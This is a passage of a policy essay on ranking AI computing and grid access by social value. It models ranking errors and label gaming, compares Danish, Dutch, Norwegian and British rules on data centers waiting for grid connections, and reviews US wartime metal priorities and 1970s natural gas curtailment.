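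Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), calling understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and arguing that people can build on machine-made proofs they haven't fully absorbed, as mathematicians already do with one another's theorems. Google DeepMind competes to solve these problems, but the argument does not depend on that.

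Suppose a company wants a million chip-hours to work on famous conjectures. Nguyen would presumably rank the project high. Some of the signatories might think it does more harm than good, even if every proof is correct. More data on AI's success rate wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the two sides largely agree on what AI can do and disagree about what mathematics is for. If an official asked a panel of experts to rank the project, the result would depend on who was on the panel.

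Ranking tasks by social value also tends to reward whatever officials can count. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher whose reply appears alongside Nguyen's, points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by their publication lists, so it is strange to blame machines for producing results efficiently. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well as for proofs. Such explanations may be closer to what the signatories value, but someone has to read each one and judge its quality, whereas software can check a proof.

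### How accurate would a ranking have to be?

Measurement errors matter only when they change which tasks run. In the three-job example, the true social values are $500 for A (junk messages), $600 for B (delivery routes) and $550 for C (antibiotic research). The grid has power for only two jobs, so the job ranked lowest has to wait.

| Job ranked last | Jobs that run | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
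| A | B and C | $1,150 |
| C | A and B | $1,100 |
| B | A and C | $1,050 |

If officials undervalue B at $450, they run A and C, and society gets $1,050. If the power went to the highest bidders, A and B would run, and society would get $1,100. The officials do worse than the market because they get one value wrong by 25 percent, even though the other two are exactly right. For comparison, leaving out one group of customers raises the Texas estimate of the value of lost load by 72 percent.

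Two jobs change places when the errors in their estimates differ by more than the gap between their true values. If no estimate is wrong by more than e dollars, the worst case is to undervalue the better job by e and overvalue the other by e. One wrong choice can therefore cost society at most 2e, and a ranking is certain to beat bidding if

2 × e × (largest possible number of wrong choices) < value lost by selling to the highest bidders

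In the example, officials can wrongly leave out at most one job, and bidding loses $50 compared with the best result. To be sure of doing better than bidding, officials must therefore value each job to within $25, or about 5 percent of its value. No study has measured AI's value nearly that precisely.

That is a demanding test, because it rules out even bad luck. Officials who rank thousands of jobs need only do better on average. A bid is also an estimate of social value, and it misses by the size of the external effect. Assume that private values, external effects and officials' errors all follow bell curves and are unrelated to one another. Officials then choose better than the market, on average, if

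spread of errors < spread of external effects × (spread of social values ÷ spread of private values)

where each spread is a standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from their average. Suppose private values have a spread of $200 and external effects a spread of $150. Social values then have a spread of $250, and officials do better if the spread of their errors is less than about $188. If the spread of external effects is only $50, the limit drops to about $52.

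A rough ranking can therefore improve on prices when tasks greatly help or harm people other than the buyer, as spam does. When most of the value goes to the buyer, as in planning delivery routes, officials would need to know the buyer's business almost as well as the buyer does to improve on prices. The formula also assumes that errors are random. If officials consistently undervalue unfamiliar work, or work by people unlike themselves, the errors add up instead of canceling out.

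### Claiming the right label

If officials allocate power or chips by label, people have a reason to claim the labels that get priority. The owner of job A could describe its junk messages as recruitment for a medical trial. If officials put medical work first, A and C would run, and society would get $1,050, the same as when officials misjudge B.

A false claim pays when

gain from the label > chance of getting caught × penalty

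Suppose a protected label lets an advertising firm use 10,000 chip-hours that it would otherwise lose, and each is worth $5 more to the firm than it costs. The firm gains $50,000. If auditors check 2 percent of claims and spot every false one among them, the penalty has to exceed $2.5 million to deter the firm. Auditing workload logs with software could raise the chance of detection, but many claims would be exaggerations that are hard to call false, such as a game company applying as an educational service after adding a few arithmetic puzzles.

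Charging for an "urgent" label on AI tasks can keep the label accurate. Charging for a "medical" label can't, because the price would discourage whoever gains least from the label, and that may well be a poor clinic.

Relabeling also makes today's usage data a less reliable basis for ranking. The people in those studies had no reason to disguise what they were doing, since no label affected how fast they got an answer. If mentioning a hospital moved a request up the queue, many more requests would mention hospitals. Customers could have an AI agent try different wordings until one got priority.

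### Would a few broad tiers be enough?

Supporters of ranking can reply that officials could sort tasks into two or three broad tiers, such as work that protects lives, ordinary work, and work that mostly harms other people, instead of putting a dollar value on each task. If officials misjudge each task's value by at most a factor of three in either direction, they can rank two tasks in the wrong order only when one is worth less than nine times as much as the other. The values of emergency medicine and junk messages usually differ by far more than that.

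Tiers can also be useful even when many tasks are misclassified. In the simple case where values are spread evenly, two equal classes with accurate labels can capture 75 percent of the gain from a perfect ranking. That falls to 60 percent if a random 10 percent of the tasks in each class belong in the other, and to 45 percent if 20 percent do. The gain disappears only when half are in the wrong class. Real mistakes would mostly involve tasks near the boundary, where a wrong label loses less social value.

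A small top tier can protect most vital requests with little computing, even if the labels are poor. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests are vital, and software catches 95 of them but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the others, or 1,998 requests. Fewer than 1 in 20 protected requests would be vital. But the service would have to protect only about 2.1 percent of its requests to keep 95 percent of the vital ones running, which is worthwhile if all requests take similar amounts of computing.

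The trade-off gets worse for everyone else as more people learn to claim the top-tier label. If 30 percent of all requests were in the top tier and the service had to cut its computing by 40 percent, everyone else would lose 57 percent of their service instead of 41. People whose tasks fall just below the cutoff also have a strong incentive to cheat, because tasks of nearly equal value just above it get much better treatment.

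A bottom tier is less vulnerable to relabeling than a top tier. If officials put junk messages in the bottom tier, B and C run and society gets the full $1,150. If A's owner passes its junk messages off as ordinary newsletters, A moves to the middle tier and outbids C, and society gets $1,100, the same as without tiers. A false claim to the top tier can do more damage, because A would then displace B. The bottom tier does worse than bidding only if officials mistakenly put a job like B in it, so its definition has to be narrow.

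## How do countries rank data centers in the queue for the grid?

Since October 2026, Danish law has allowed grid companies to sort connection applications into four broad tiers by their importance to society, and most new data centers come last. The Netherlands gives hospitals, schools and a list of other users priority over everyone else. The United Kingdom wants to move some AI data centers forward, while Norway's energy minister rejects the idea that politicians should choose between industries. All four countries have a years-long shortage of grid connections, so their officials judge planned buildings and whole sectors rather than computing jobs.

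### Denmark's overfull queue

Energinet, the state-owned company that runs Denmark's high-voltage grid, stopped approving new connections in March 2026 because applicants wanted far more capacity than the grid had. In May it admitted that demand had grown surprisingly fast and said that very large projects might have to wait five to ten years, according to B.T.'s *Nye datacentre kan ikke få adgang til det pressede danske elnet* (2026). The national audit office was among those who blamed Energinet for expanding the grid too slowly.

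Østergaard's *Energinet* (2026) reports that by October, Denmark's grid queue held more than 300 projects, with requests totaling about 57 gigawatts. The whole country uses about 7 gigawatts at its peak. The request for a single hydrogen plant or data center can exceed 1 gigawatt.

That comparison makes the queue look somewhat worse than it is, because some applicants want to sell power. Green's *Batteries and data centres shut out of Danish grid for now* (2026) gives Energinet's breakdown from the end of November.

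| Applicants | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Mainly households and critical functions | about 9 gigawatts |
| Electrification, hydrogen and renewable power | 8 gigawatts of consumption, 13 of production |
| Batteries and data centers | about 23 gigawatts |

These groups add up to 53 gigawatts, a little less than the whole queue. Excluding the 13 gigawatts of production leaves about 40, still nearly six times the national peak.

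The shortage is also worse in some places than others. In North Jutland and around the port of Esbjerg, Energinet has signed contracts for more capacity than its approved expansion plans will provide after it reserves some for ordinary growth, according to Gelbjerg-Hansen's *Akutplan for elnettet vedtaget* (2026).

Energinet used to handle large applications one at a time in the order they arrived, so a data center that applied in January would be ahead of a hospital that applied in June. In May it began collecting applications in batches and ranking them by how far along each project was and how well it suited the grid. But it had not asked the energy regulator to approve the method. In September the regulator gave Energinet six months to describe the method in full and said it would check that the method was objective and did not discriminate, according to B.T.'s *Energinet får påbud for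 metode til at prioritere nye tilslutninger* (2026). Energinet could keep using the method in the meantime.

### The four categories

The government wanted to rank applicants by purpose as well. On June 17 Samira Nawa, the minister for climate and energy, proposed an emergency plan that would put the needs of society first and send foreign data centers to the back of the queue, behind defense, health care and families buying electric cars (B.T.'s *Regeringen vil med akutplan skubbe datacentre bag i køen på elnettet* (2026)). A broad majority in parliament passed the plan on October 1, and Energinet could use the new priorities from October 12.

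Datacenter Forum's *Danish government presents emergency plan for electricity grid* (2026) lists the categories.

| Category | Who belongs in it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Protected needs, such as those of households and small businesses, and critical functions such as health care and defense, including data centers linked to those functions |
| 2 | Electric transport, heating and industry, renewable power, carbon capture, hydrogen and other projects |
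| 3 | Batteries and other projects that store energy or support the power system |
| 4 | Certain large consumers, initially data centers |

The word "initially" means that other large consumers could join the last category later. Parliament also left much of the detail to the minister, who can set rules for grid companies. Landbrug & Fødevarer, the farming and food lobby, made this point about the draft bill in *Høring over forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om elforsyning* (2026).

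The order depends on more than size. A hydrogen plant can be as large as a data center but ranks two categories higher because the government counts it toward the move away from fossil fuels. The official reasons for putting data centers last are that they can usually be built anywhere and that their consumption pattern may strain the grid. Some politicians who voted for the plan had broader reasons. In Klima-, Energi- og Forsyningsministeriet's *Bredt flertal har stemt for akutplanen for elnettet* (2026), the energy spokesperson of the Socialist People's Party warns that global technology companies' data centers could block public transport and district heating. The Red-Green Alliance's spokesperson is pleased that data centers are at the back of the queue and Danish homes are at the front.

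European law allows such distinctions. The Danish energy agency, Energistyrelsen, cites European Commission guidance from December 10, 2025, under which grid companies do not have to connect applicants in order of arrival, and the ban on discrimination requires them to treat similar users in similar circumstances alike. Denmark can therefore rank a data center below a hospital, but would find it harder to defend favoring one data center over another like it.

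The exception for critical functions creates a problem of this kind. A hospital cannot work without its patient records, so the computers that hold them deserve the hospital's rank, but they may share a building with computers that serve many other customers. Suppose a cloud company plans a 100-megawatt data center, with 5 megawatts for hospital records and emergency calls and 95 for anyone who wants to rent chips. If the whole site moves up to category 1, the other 95 megawatts also move ahead of every district heating plant in category 2. If the site stays in category 4, the hospital's system waits too. Officials could give a high rank to the 5 megawatts alone, but then the developer would gain by overstating that share. Norway faces the same difficulty with its plan to stop sites that "mainly" mine cryptocurrency.

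Bloomberg's *Denmark Publishes Emergency Grid Law That Puts Data Centers Last* (2026) explains that grid companies could also refuse a data center if there isn't enough capacity for it. A developer who may have to wait ten years is often better off with a clear refusal than a place at the back of the queue. Energinet also benefits, because it can plan new lines without guessing whether the project will go ahead.

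Batteries and data centers can improve their chances through "grid-friendliness", which Bloomberg describes as a willingness to vary their demand to suit the grid. So far this has helped them little. A flexible data center needs a contract that lets it draw power only when the lines have spare capacity, like the non-firm service that some US grid operators offer. The parties behind the law gave Danish grid companies a year to develop new contracts. According to the Conservative Party's energy spokesperson, the parties will review the rules in 2027 and discuss whether the minister should be able to order the companies to submit such contracts.

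The ranking's effects will outlast the ranking itself, which the Conservatives and the Liberals both insist is a temporary crisis measure. A project that gets a connection will probably keep it for decades, though a data center that Energinet turns away this year can apply again under different rules.

### The first decisions

On November 13 Energinet began to hand out capacity again. It had room for category 1 and expected to connect the great majority of projects in category 2, according to B.T.'s *Virksomheder kan igen blive tilsluttet det pressede elnet* (2026). A high rank puts a company ahead of others in the queue, but it doesn't speed up construction. Less than two weeks later, more than 50 of the companies given room learned they might have to wait up to five years because Energinet first had to expand some of its technical installations (Kristensen's *Først var der Energinet-jubel*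 (2026)).

On November 30 Energinet announced that it had no room for new projects in categories 3 and 4. These projects must wait until it expands the grid or finds other ways to connect them, and the acting chief executive, Søren Dupont Kristensen, said he could not promise concrete solutions in the short term. In October he had said only that giving them full access looked difficult, and Energinet was studying limited access for customers willing to use power when the grid had room. On November 27 it met with its customers and Green Power Denmark, an industry group, for the first of several meetings about new kinds of connection. For now, even a very flexible new data center cannot connect, and ranking batteries above data centers has no practical effect.

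Data centers that already had connections or signed agreements kept their places. They total 2 gigawatts, according to Børding's *Energinet slår fast* (2026). At full power they would draw the equivalent of more than a quarter of today's national peak demand, so the old rule of first come, first served still matters a great deal. A developer who signed an agreement just before the March pause has been promised power, while one who applied a month later with an identical project is last in line.

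A project's rank also depends on what it is combined with. Fifteen renewable energy projects that included batteries got capacity in category 2, with 0.6 gigawatts for feeding power into the grid and 0.4 for drawing it. Stand-alone battery parks belong in category 3 and got none. This makes technical sense because a battery beside a solar farm can store power that the lines have no room to carry. But data center developers now have a similar incentive to find partners with a higher rank. For instance, a developer might offer a data center's waste heat to a town's heating network and ask Energinet to treat the site as a heating project.

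Few people in Denmark seem to oppose ranking itself. KL (2026), the association of Danish municipalities, welcomed the bill in its July comments, as did the consulting engineers in FRI's *Høringssvar vedr. forslag til lov om ændring af lov om elforsyning*. The more common complaint is that ranking adds no capacity. Customers in categories 1 and 2 alone want to draw about 17 gigawatts, more than twice the current peak, although they would not all draw it at once. Green reports that Troels Ranis of the Confederation of Danish Industry called the emergency priorities necessary, but said that Denmark can't "prioritise our way out" of having too small a grid.

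### The industry's objections

Henrik Hansen, who heads the Danish data center industry's trade association, thinks officials should judge each project by its maturity and possibilities instead of sending a whole sector to the back of the queue. He also argues that flexible data centers could be a "strong partner" for the grid, according to Gelbjerg-Hansen's *Datacenter-direktør vil være en del af løsningen for hårdt presset elnet* (2026).

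A grid company that favors mature projects wastes less capacity on speculation, because a developer who already has land, permits and money will probably use the connection. But if a data center and a heating plant are both ready to build and the grid has room for only one, the company can't tell from their maturity which is worth more to the country.

Flexibility helps most where the lines are full for only a few hours a year. If a line is full for much of the year, as could happen where Energinet has promised too much, the data center would have to stop so often that it might not be worth building.

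Hansen also argues that because data centers take years to plan, investors will build elsewhere if Denmark becomes less predictable than its neighbors. He expects this to weaken the country's base for AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity. The government ranks data centers low partly because they can go elsewhere, so the two sides agree on that point but disagree about how much Denmark would lose. A chatbot running in Sweden can serve Danish users, but Denmark would lose investment and some control over the computers it relies on. Søren Dupont Kristensen seems to share part of this concern. In the statement turning data centers away, he also said that having them on Danish and European soil was becoming more important for independence.

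Hansen did welcome the government's promise to work separately on how data centers could connect. He also supports the plan to draw up a wider strategy for energy infrastructure, which would deal with the shortage itself.

### How a Dutch court tested the ranking

The Netherlands has ranked applicants since 2024, and its highest administrative court for economic cases has ruled on the method. Many parts of the Dutch grid are full. Grid companies used to keep waiting lists in order of application, until the energy regulator, the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), let them move some projects up the list.

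ACM created three priority categories. Projects that free up capacity for others, such as some energy storage, come first. Security, which includes hospitals, the police and national defense, comes second. Basic needs such as housing and schools come third. Everyone else waits behind these three categories in the old order.

Fourteen companies and trade associations appealed. According to ACM's *Response to CBb ruling* (2025), they agreed that grid companies should be able to favor socially important projects, but thought they belonged among those projects or in a different category. ACM replied that priority stops working if too many users have it.

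A simple example supports ACM. Suppose a district can connect 20 megawatts a year and its applicants want 200. If the priority users want 15 megawatts, they can all connect in the first year. If ACM lengthens the list until priority users want 100, some of them, possibly including a hospital, will wait five years.

On March 11, 2025, the court accepted this reasoning. It confirmed that ACM may set its own priorities and did not order it to add anyone to the list. But it found that ACM had not adequately assessed or explained why some parties were on the list and others were not. The court overturned the decision and gave ACM until January 1, 2026, to replace it, leaving the old rules in force until then.

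ACM kept the three categories and wrote explicit tests for security and basic needs. ACM asks whether a lack of grid capacity would seriously endanger national security, essential public services or the functioning of Dutch society. The activity must also serve a major public interest in the Netherlands, and there must be no realistic alternative within the European Union. ACM consulted the climate minister and considered a hardship clause that would let it favor a particular user in exceptional cases, according to its draft decision (ACM (2025)). It then received 106 public responses.

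ACM's *Giving priority to projects that contribute to major social objectives remains possible* lists customs, the blood supply, sewage treatment, secure communication channels and "highly sensitive technologies" among the additions to the security category. ACM also added public transport, shared housing, telecommunication and some gas storage to the basic needs category.

Data centers are not on the list as a sector, so an ordinary one waits behind every priority user in its area. It would also struggle to pass ACM's tests, because a data center in Germany or Ireland can often do the same work. One that carries emergency communications has a better case, since it performs a listed function. A data center with large batteries might try to qualify as a project that frees up capacity, but it would have to make room for other users, and limiting its own new demand would probably not be enough.

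The test of European alternatives works well when only one country applies it. If Denmark, the Netherlands and their neighbors all conclude that a data center could go elsewhere in Europe, there may soon be few places left for it to go.

### Shops, batteries and hospitals

The new Dutch framework took effect on January 1, 2026, but for another six months grid companies undermined it by continuing to reserve capacity for small users. These are users with a connection of up to three times 80 amps, or about 55 kilowatts. A new restaurant could therefore always connect, while a hospital that needed more power had to join the waiting list. ACM pointed out that the size of a connection is unrelated to the user's social value.

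Since July 1, small users without priority have also had to join the waiting list, according to *Priority during power grid shortage*, a guide from the Dutch enterprise agency RVO. Homes and schools can still use the remaining reserve. The new procedure should be fully in place by January 1, 2027.

Denmark, by contrast, put small businesses in category 1. The two countries also disagree about several other users.

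| Applicant | Denmark | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Category 1 | Priority for security, after projects that free up capacity |
| New homes | Category 1 | Priority for basic needs, after security |
| Small shop | Category 1 | No priority |
| Battery park | Category 3, no room at present | Highest priority if it frees up capacity |
| Ordinary data center | Category 4, no room at present | No priority |

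Both governments want to protect hospitals and homes, and neither gives an ordinary data center any advantage. They treat batteries differently. A battery can relieve a crowded line by charging when the line has spare capacity and supplying power when it is full, but it can also make the crowding worse if its owner charges at the wrong time because power is cheap. ACM therefore gives priority only to battery projects that create room on the grid, whereas Denmark's categories sort batteries mainly by type. Østergaard reports that several groups had criticized the low rank of batteries, and Energinet says it wants to find ways to connect them that take pressure off the grid.

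### Norway and the United Kingdom

Norway's energy minister, Terje Aasland, rejected the Danish approach in June. He does not think politicians should decide which industries get power first, according to Solberg's *Danmark vil sende datasentre bakerst i strømkøen* (2026). The Norwegian government has proposed one exception, priority connections for national security, in its bill *Endringer i energiloven mv* (2025–2026 session).

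This is much narrower than the lists in Denmark and the Netherlands. A military base could benefit, but a school or a steel plant would need to show a link to national security. The principle means officials don't have to compare a battery factory with a data center, but politics can still affect the queue. If grid companies give capacity to whoever is ready first, a data center developer with plenty of money may get it before a factory that is still raising funds.

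Norway is also moving toward choosing data centers in other ways. Datacenter Forum reports that the country has halted new grid reservations for data centers, and the digitalization ministry's licensing plan would favor useful ones. The queue rules may therefore continue to reflect Aasland's objection while another ministry decides which data centers can join the queue.

The United Kingdom has a larger queue and different aims. The capacity promised to projects waiting to draw power rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 in June 2025, according to figures from the energy regulator Ofgem cited by Computer Weekly. The country's peak demand on February 11, 2026 was 45 gigawatts. Many applicants were data centers. Energy minister Michael Shanks blamed speculative applications for the queue's growth.

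Under planned reforms, the British government would publish a list of strategically important projects that would go to the front of the grid queue as capacity becomes available. The list would include AI growth zones, areas the government has chosen for large AI data centers. According to Bloomberg, the government hopes to gain from the surge of investment in AI computing. A data center outside these zones would get priority only if it were listed individually.

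If much of the British queue is speculative, moving AI sites forward may do little harm to other users, because many of the projects they overtake would never have been built. But a factory or housing estate that is ready for power waits longer when a growth zone overtakes it. Similarly, Denmark's policy of ranking data centers last helps a heating plant only if those data centers would otherwise have used the capacity.

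### One building in four queues

Suppose a company wants to build the same 100-megawatt AI data center in each of these countries. The data center has no link to hospitals or defense and will rent its chips to anyone. Denmark would put it in the lowest category and offer it no connection. In the Netherlands, it would wait behind priority users wherever the grid is full. Norway's energy minister would not rank it by industry, though a new license might depend on its usefulness. In a British growth zone, it could go to the front of the queue.

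The differences come largely from what each government counts. British ministers stress the investment that AI brings, while Danish ministers stress the homes and green projects that need the same lines. ACM looks at the harm that users would suffer without a connection. A country could reasonably count all of these, but it would have to decide how much investment makes up for a delayed heating plant, and none of the four has published how it would make that trade-off. The harm a data center does also depends on its location, since it may do little beside a wind farm with power to spare but a good deal near Esbjerg.

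None of the officials who manage these queues know which jobs a data center will run. If a developer applied in 2026 and waited five years, the first job would start in 2031, probably on chips that nobody sells yet and for customers who haven't signed up. The tenants could change a year later. A Danish data center that reached category 1 because it held hospital records could lose the hospital's contract, rent the space to an advertising firm, and still keep its place on the grid. To prevent this, the grid company would have to write the promised use into the connection agreement, and someone would have to keep checking how the site was used for as long as it ran.

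## What happened when governments ranked users of gas and steel?

Denmark's ranking of grid applicants is only two months old, so nobody knows yet how well it will work, but two older American rankings ran their full course. Federal officials ranked orders for metal during the Second World War and users of natural gas in the 1970s. The wartime ratings broke down in less than two years, and officials replaced them with fixed quantities of metal. The gas ranking mostly kept homes warm, but customers fought over it in court for years, and it did nothing to end the shortage.

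### Every order becomes urgent

In the summer of 1940 the US military began to attach priority ratings to its most pressing orders. A factory had to fill the highest-rated order first, however long the others had waited. The first ratings were A, B and C, each with ten grades, according to *Defensive War*, part of the US Bureau of the Budget's official history of the wartime government. An order rated A-1 came before one rated A-2.

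Contractors could pass their ratings on to suppliers. A shipyard with an A-1 order could put A-1 on any steel, wire or valves it thought it needed. This saved officials from rating every purchase, but it let thousands of companies hand out top ratings themselves.

*The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) explains why the top rating, A-1, spread so fast. An official who gave an order a low rating could be blamed if it arrived late, but faced no penalty for an unnecessary A-1. Contractors had a similar reason to put A-1 on everything they bought. People at the time called this "priority inflation" and said a rating had become merely a "hunting license" for materials.

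Suppose a mill can make 100 tons of steel a month. If orders for 20 tons have the top rating, the mill fills them at once. If orders for 150 tons have it, a third of that steel will be late, and the mill can't use the rating to decide which third. In November 1941 officials split the top rating, A-1, into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later they added AA and AAA above those. But they had not limited how many orders could get a high rating, so the higher grades could also end up with more orders than mills could fill.

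After the attack on Pearl Harbor, military and other agencies placed more than $100 billion of contracts in six months, more than the whole economy had produced in its best earlier year. Merchant shipbuilding took steel from the Navy, and the Navy took aluminum from aircraft production. Some locomotive factories switched to making tanks when the country needed locomotives more. In June 1942 manufacturers sent Washington as many as 130,000 applications for priority ratings a week. That summer and fall, scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds, closed briefly for lack of materials, according to *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same history.

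The available factories couldn't have filled all those contracts under any ranking. But the ratings made the excess hard to see, because they specified no tonnage and had no expiry date. Officials therefore couldn't add them up and compare the total with what the mills could make.

### Tons instead of letters

The War Production Board, which took charge of the war economy in January 1942, first tried to set each factory's share of materials itself. Under its Production Requirements Plan, about 30,000 metalworking plants had to report their products, ratings, stocks and needs. The board would then cut their requests to fit the supply. Opponents pointed out that companies making components seldom knew where their parts would end up. They also warned that a plant making a vital bombsight part might have to close because its form had gone missing. The board had too few staff to run the plan well,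 and the Army opposed it.

In November 1942 the board announced a simpler system, the Controlled Materials Plan, which covered only steel, copper and aluminum. "Claimant agencies" such as the War Department, the Navy and the Maritime Commission told the board how much of each metal they needed. The board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed tonnage for the quarter. The agency trimmed its programs to fit and divided its tonnage among its main contractors, who passed shares on to their suppliers. Each share came with an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket at the mill. Anyone who cheated could be fined $10,000 and imprisoned for a year.

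There were seven claimant agencies at first and fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943). The board therefore divided the metal among a few agencies and could leave most of the finer choices to them. Under the old ratings, the Navy lost nothing by calling every ship urgent, but once it had a fixed tonnage of steel, any extra for one ship had to come from another.

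Agencies still exaggerated their needs, but the board's allotments limited what they gained by doing so. For the last quarter of 1943 they asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5 percent more than the board expected the mills to make. The board allotted 16.9 million, still almost 10 percent more than expected output, perhaps to keep the mills under pressure.

### Did the plan win the war?

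Many historians have given the plan much of the credit for American war production. The journalist Eliot Janeway noted that munitions output rose from a little over $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943, and wrote that the plan "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower".

Landon-Lane and Rockoff show that the plan came too late to explain most of the growth in munitions production. It started on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July. By then, monthly munitions production had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak. Estimates by the economist Simon Kuznets, which allow for inefficiency in new war factories, show that net war output grew only 2.3 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 1943. Growth in most kinds of munitions sped up in January 1942 and slowed in late 1943 or in 1944. Ammunition was the only kind whose growth sped up again in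 between, in February 1943, before the plan took effect.

Metal was also getting easier to find. In the third quarter of 1943 the agencies passed on to their contractors only 93.2 percent of the carbon steel they had received. Some may have been hoarding, but agencies very short of steel would probably have used nearly all of it. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminum in October, and both then fell because orders fell.

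Landon-Lane and Rockoff think that factories took time to build and that the market did much of the coordinating, and they compare the mobilization to the California gold rush. Their evidence is strong against the claim that the plan doubled production, but weaker against the claim that it had a smaller benefit. Output figures don't measure whether steel went to the right weapons, and some agencies may have started trimming their programs when the board announced the plan. The clearest improvement was that agencies had to state their claims in tons for a particular quarter, so officials could see when they had promised too much.

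### From households to large boilers

The gas shortage began with a price ceiling. After a Supreme Court decision in 1954, the Federal Power Commission limited what producers could charge for gas sold across state lines. By the early 1970s customers wanted more gas at that price than producers would supply. The ceiling did not apply to gas sold in the state where it was produced, so producers in Texas and Louisiana had a reason to sell their gas in-state.

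In 1971 the commission began telling pipeline companies how to plan cuts. The procedure it had chosen for speed gave it no power to impose its own plans, so it urged the companies to follow its guidelines, as the court recounts in *Hercules Incorporated v. Federal Power Commission*. In January 1973 the commission told the industry to base cuts on what each customer used the gas for, rather than cut all customers in proportion to their contracts. Its ranking of uses is still in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Utilization and conservation of natural resources*. Simplified, it reads as follows.

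| Rank | Users |
|---|---|
| 1 | Homes, and businesses using less than 50,000 cubic feet on a peak day |
| 2 | Larger businesses and institutions; factories that need gas as a raw material, for precise heat or to prevent damage; gas going into storage |
| 3 | Industrial uses not listed elsewhere |
| 4 and 5 | Large boilers with firm contracts that could burn another fuel, with the largest in rank 5 |
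| 6 to 9 | Users with interruptible contracts that could burn another fuel, with the largest in rank 9 |

A pipeline had to cut off one rank completely before cutting the next. Large boilers ranked low because they could burn oil or coal, whereas a family with a gas furnace usually had no other heating. A factory's rank did not depend on what its products were worth, so a brewery and a vaccine maker with identical boilers and contracts got the same rank. An engineer could check that rank by inspecting the equipment.

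The commission also treated customers as able to switch if they could have used another fuel, even if they had never installed the equipment. Otherwise a factory could have protected its gas supply by not buying an oil burner.

Auditors at the GAO, which investigates federal programs for Congress, expected the ranking to also help air quality by keeping clean-burning gas in homes and small businesses.

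### Arguments over who belonged where

Pipeline companies knew how much gas a city utility took, but not what the utility's customers used it for. So they had to get a breakdown of uses from their wholesale customers, as the appeals judge Frank Coffin explained in a 1978 ruling. A company that wanted an exemption had to list its gas use by purpose, its backup fuel and suppliers, the prices of both fuels, and everything it had done to save energy.

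Power companies had particular reason to object, because the rules treated electricity generation as an industrial use, and the gas burned for it as boiler fuel, even when the electricity went to homes. In *Arkansas Power Light Company v. Federal Power Commission*, one of them contested the plan for a single pipeline. The commission had modified that plan's priorities and definitions in April 1973 and rejected further petitions that June. A Danish data center that holds hospital records raises the same difficulty, because its rank depends on whether officials classify it by the building or by the people it serves.

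Congress changed the order in 1978 by giving "essential agricultural uses" special protection. At first this covered gas for boilers in factories that made fertilizer, animal feed or food. Federal regulators told pipelines to remove that boiler fuel from the category in August 1981, after a court ruling and more than eight years after the first list.

### The winter of 1976–77

January 1977 was one of the coldest months on record in much of the eastern United States. Pipeline companies cut off all the boilers they could, then moved up the list to factories and schools. Most homes kept their heat, as the commission had intended, but by contemporary estimates factories sent home more than a million workers.

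During the cold, a pipeline short of gas could shut down a factory in rank 2 while a better-supplied pipeline still served boilers in rank 5, because each pipeline applied the ranking only to its own customers. In early February Congress let the president move gas between pipelines and allowed emergency purchases above the price ceilings. According to the GAO, the commission had already let some industrial users buy directly from producers, which gave them access to gas that would otherwise have stayed in the producing states. Factories could then outbid less urgent users for at least some of the supply.

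In 1978 Congress began to raise the price ceilings in stages, and in 1989 it voted to remove the last of them. By the early 1980s the shortage had become a surplus. Higher prices contributed by encouraging drilling and conservation, though a recession also reduced demand.

Some of the official ranking stayed in force after the shortage ended. Another 1978 law restricted the use of gas in new power plants and large boilers, and Congress did not repeal most of it until 1987. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission called the list of nine ranks outdated in *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled "Zero-Based Budgeting to Unleash American Energy"* (2025), because the list was written before pipelines separated their transport business from their gas sales. The list was due to lapse on December 5, 2026, unless the agency extended it.

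### What the wrong homes cost

Davis and Kilian (2011), in *The Allocative Cost of Price Ceilings in the U.S. Residential Market*, estimated how much was lost because the price ceilings left some households without gas while others that valued it less had it. To estimate which households valued gas most, they modeled each household's choice of whether to use gas and how much to burn. The loss averaged $3.6 billion a year, and including it nearly tripled earlier estimates of what the ceilings cost consumers.

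Suppose a family in an older house would pay $300 a year more for gas than the capped price, and a family in a new house would pay $700 more. If the older house already has a connection and the utility accepts no new customers, society loses $400 a year. The families can't fix this by trading because households can't resell piped gas.

Both families are in rank 1, so even a perfect ordering of the nine ranks would not have prevented the loss in this estimate. To prevent it, officials would have needed to know how much each household valued gas, which a market price would have revealed. The estimate does not measure how well the commission ranked homes against factories.

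The damage also lasted, because a house built with an oil furnace may burn oil for decades. Hill (2025), in *The Environmental Consequences of Price Regulation*, estimates that the ceilings caused an average of $9.13 billion a year in harm from emissions through 2019, thirty years after they ended. The largest losses were in the Northeast and Mid-Atlantic.

### Would AI be easier to ranking officials than steel or gas?

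The two cases suggest that ranking works best when people agree on a goal, there are few users to rank, officials can see what the users do, and the emergency is short.

| Condition | Metals in wartime | Gas in the 1970s | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed goal | Winning the war | Keeping homes warm, with little agreement below that | Rare outside an emergency such as a pandemic |
| Few users | 7 to 14 agencies under the final plan | Few pipelines, but many customers | A few large AI companies, but billions of requests |
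| Visible uses | Mostly, since steel became ships and tanks | Mostly, since inspectors could see the equipment | Power draw is visible, but the purpose of a job usually isn't |
| Short emergency | About three years | Most of a decade | Hours for peak power, months for chips, years for grid connections |

A shared goal doesn't fully settle who should get a scarce resource. Officials in Washington all wanted to win the war, but the Navy and the shipbuilders still fought over steel. AI companies' customers don't even share a goal. The COVID-19 computing consortium came closest to having a shared goal, but its reviewers only had to compare projects on one disease.

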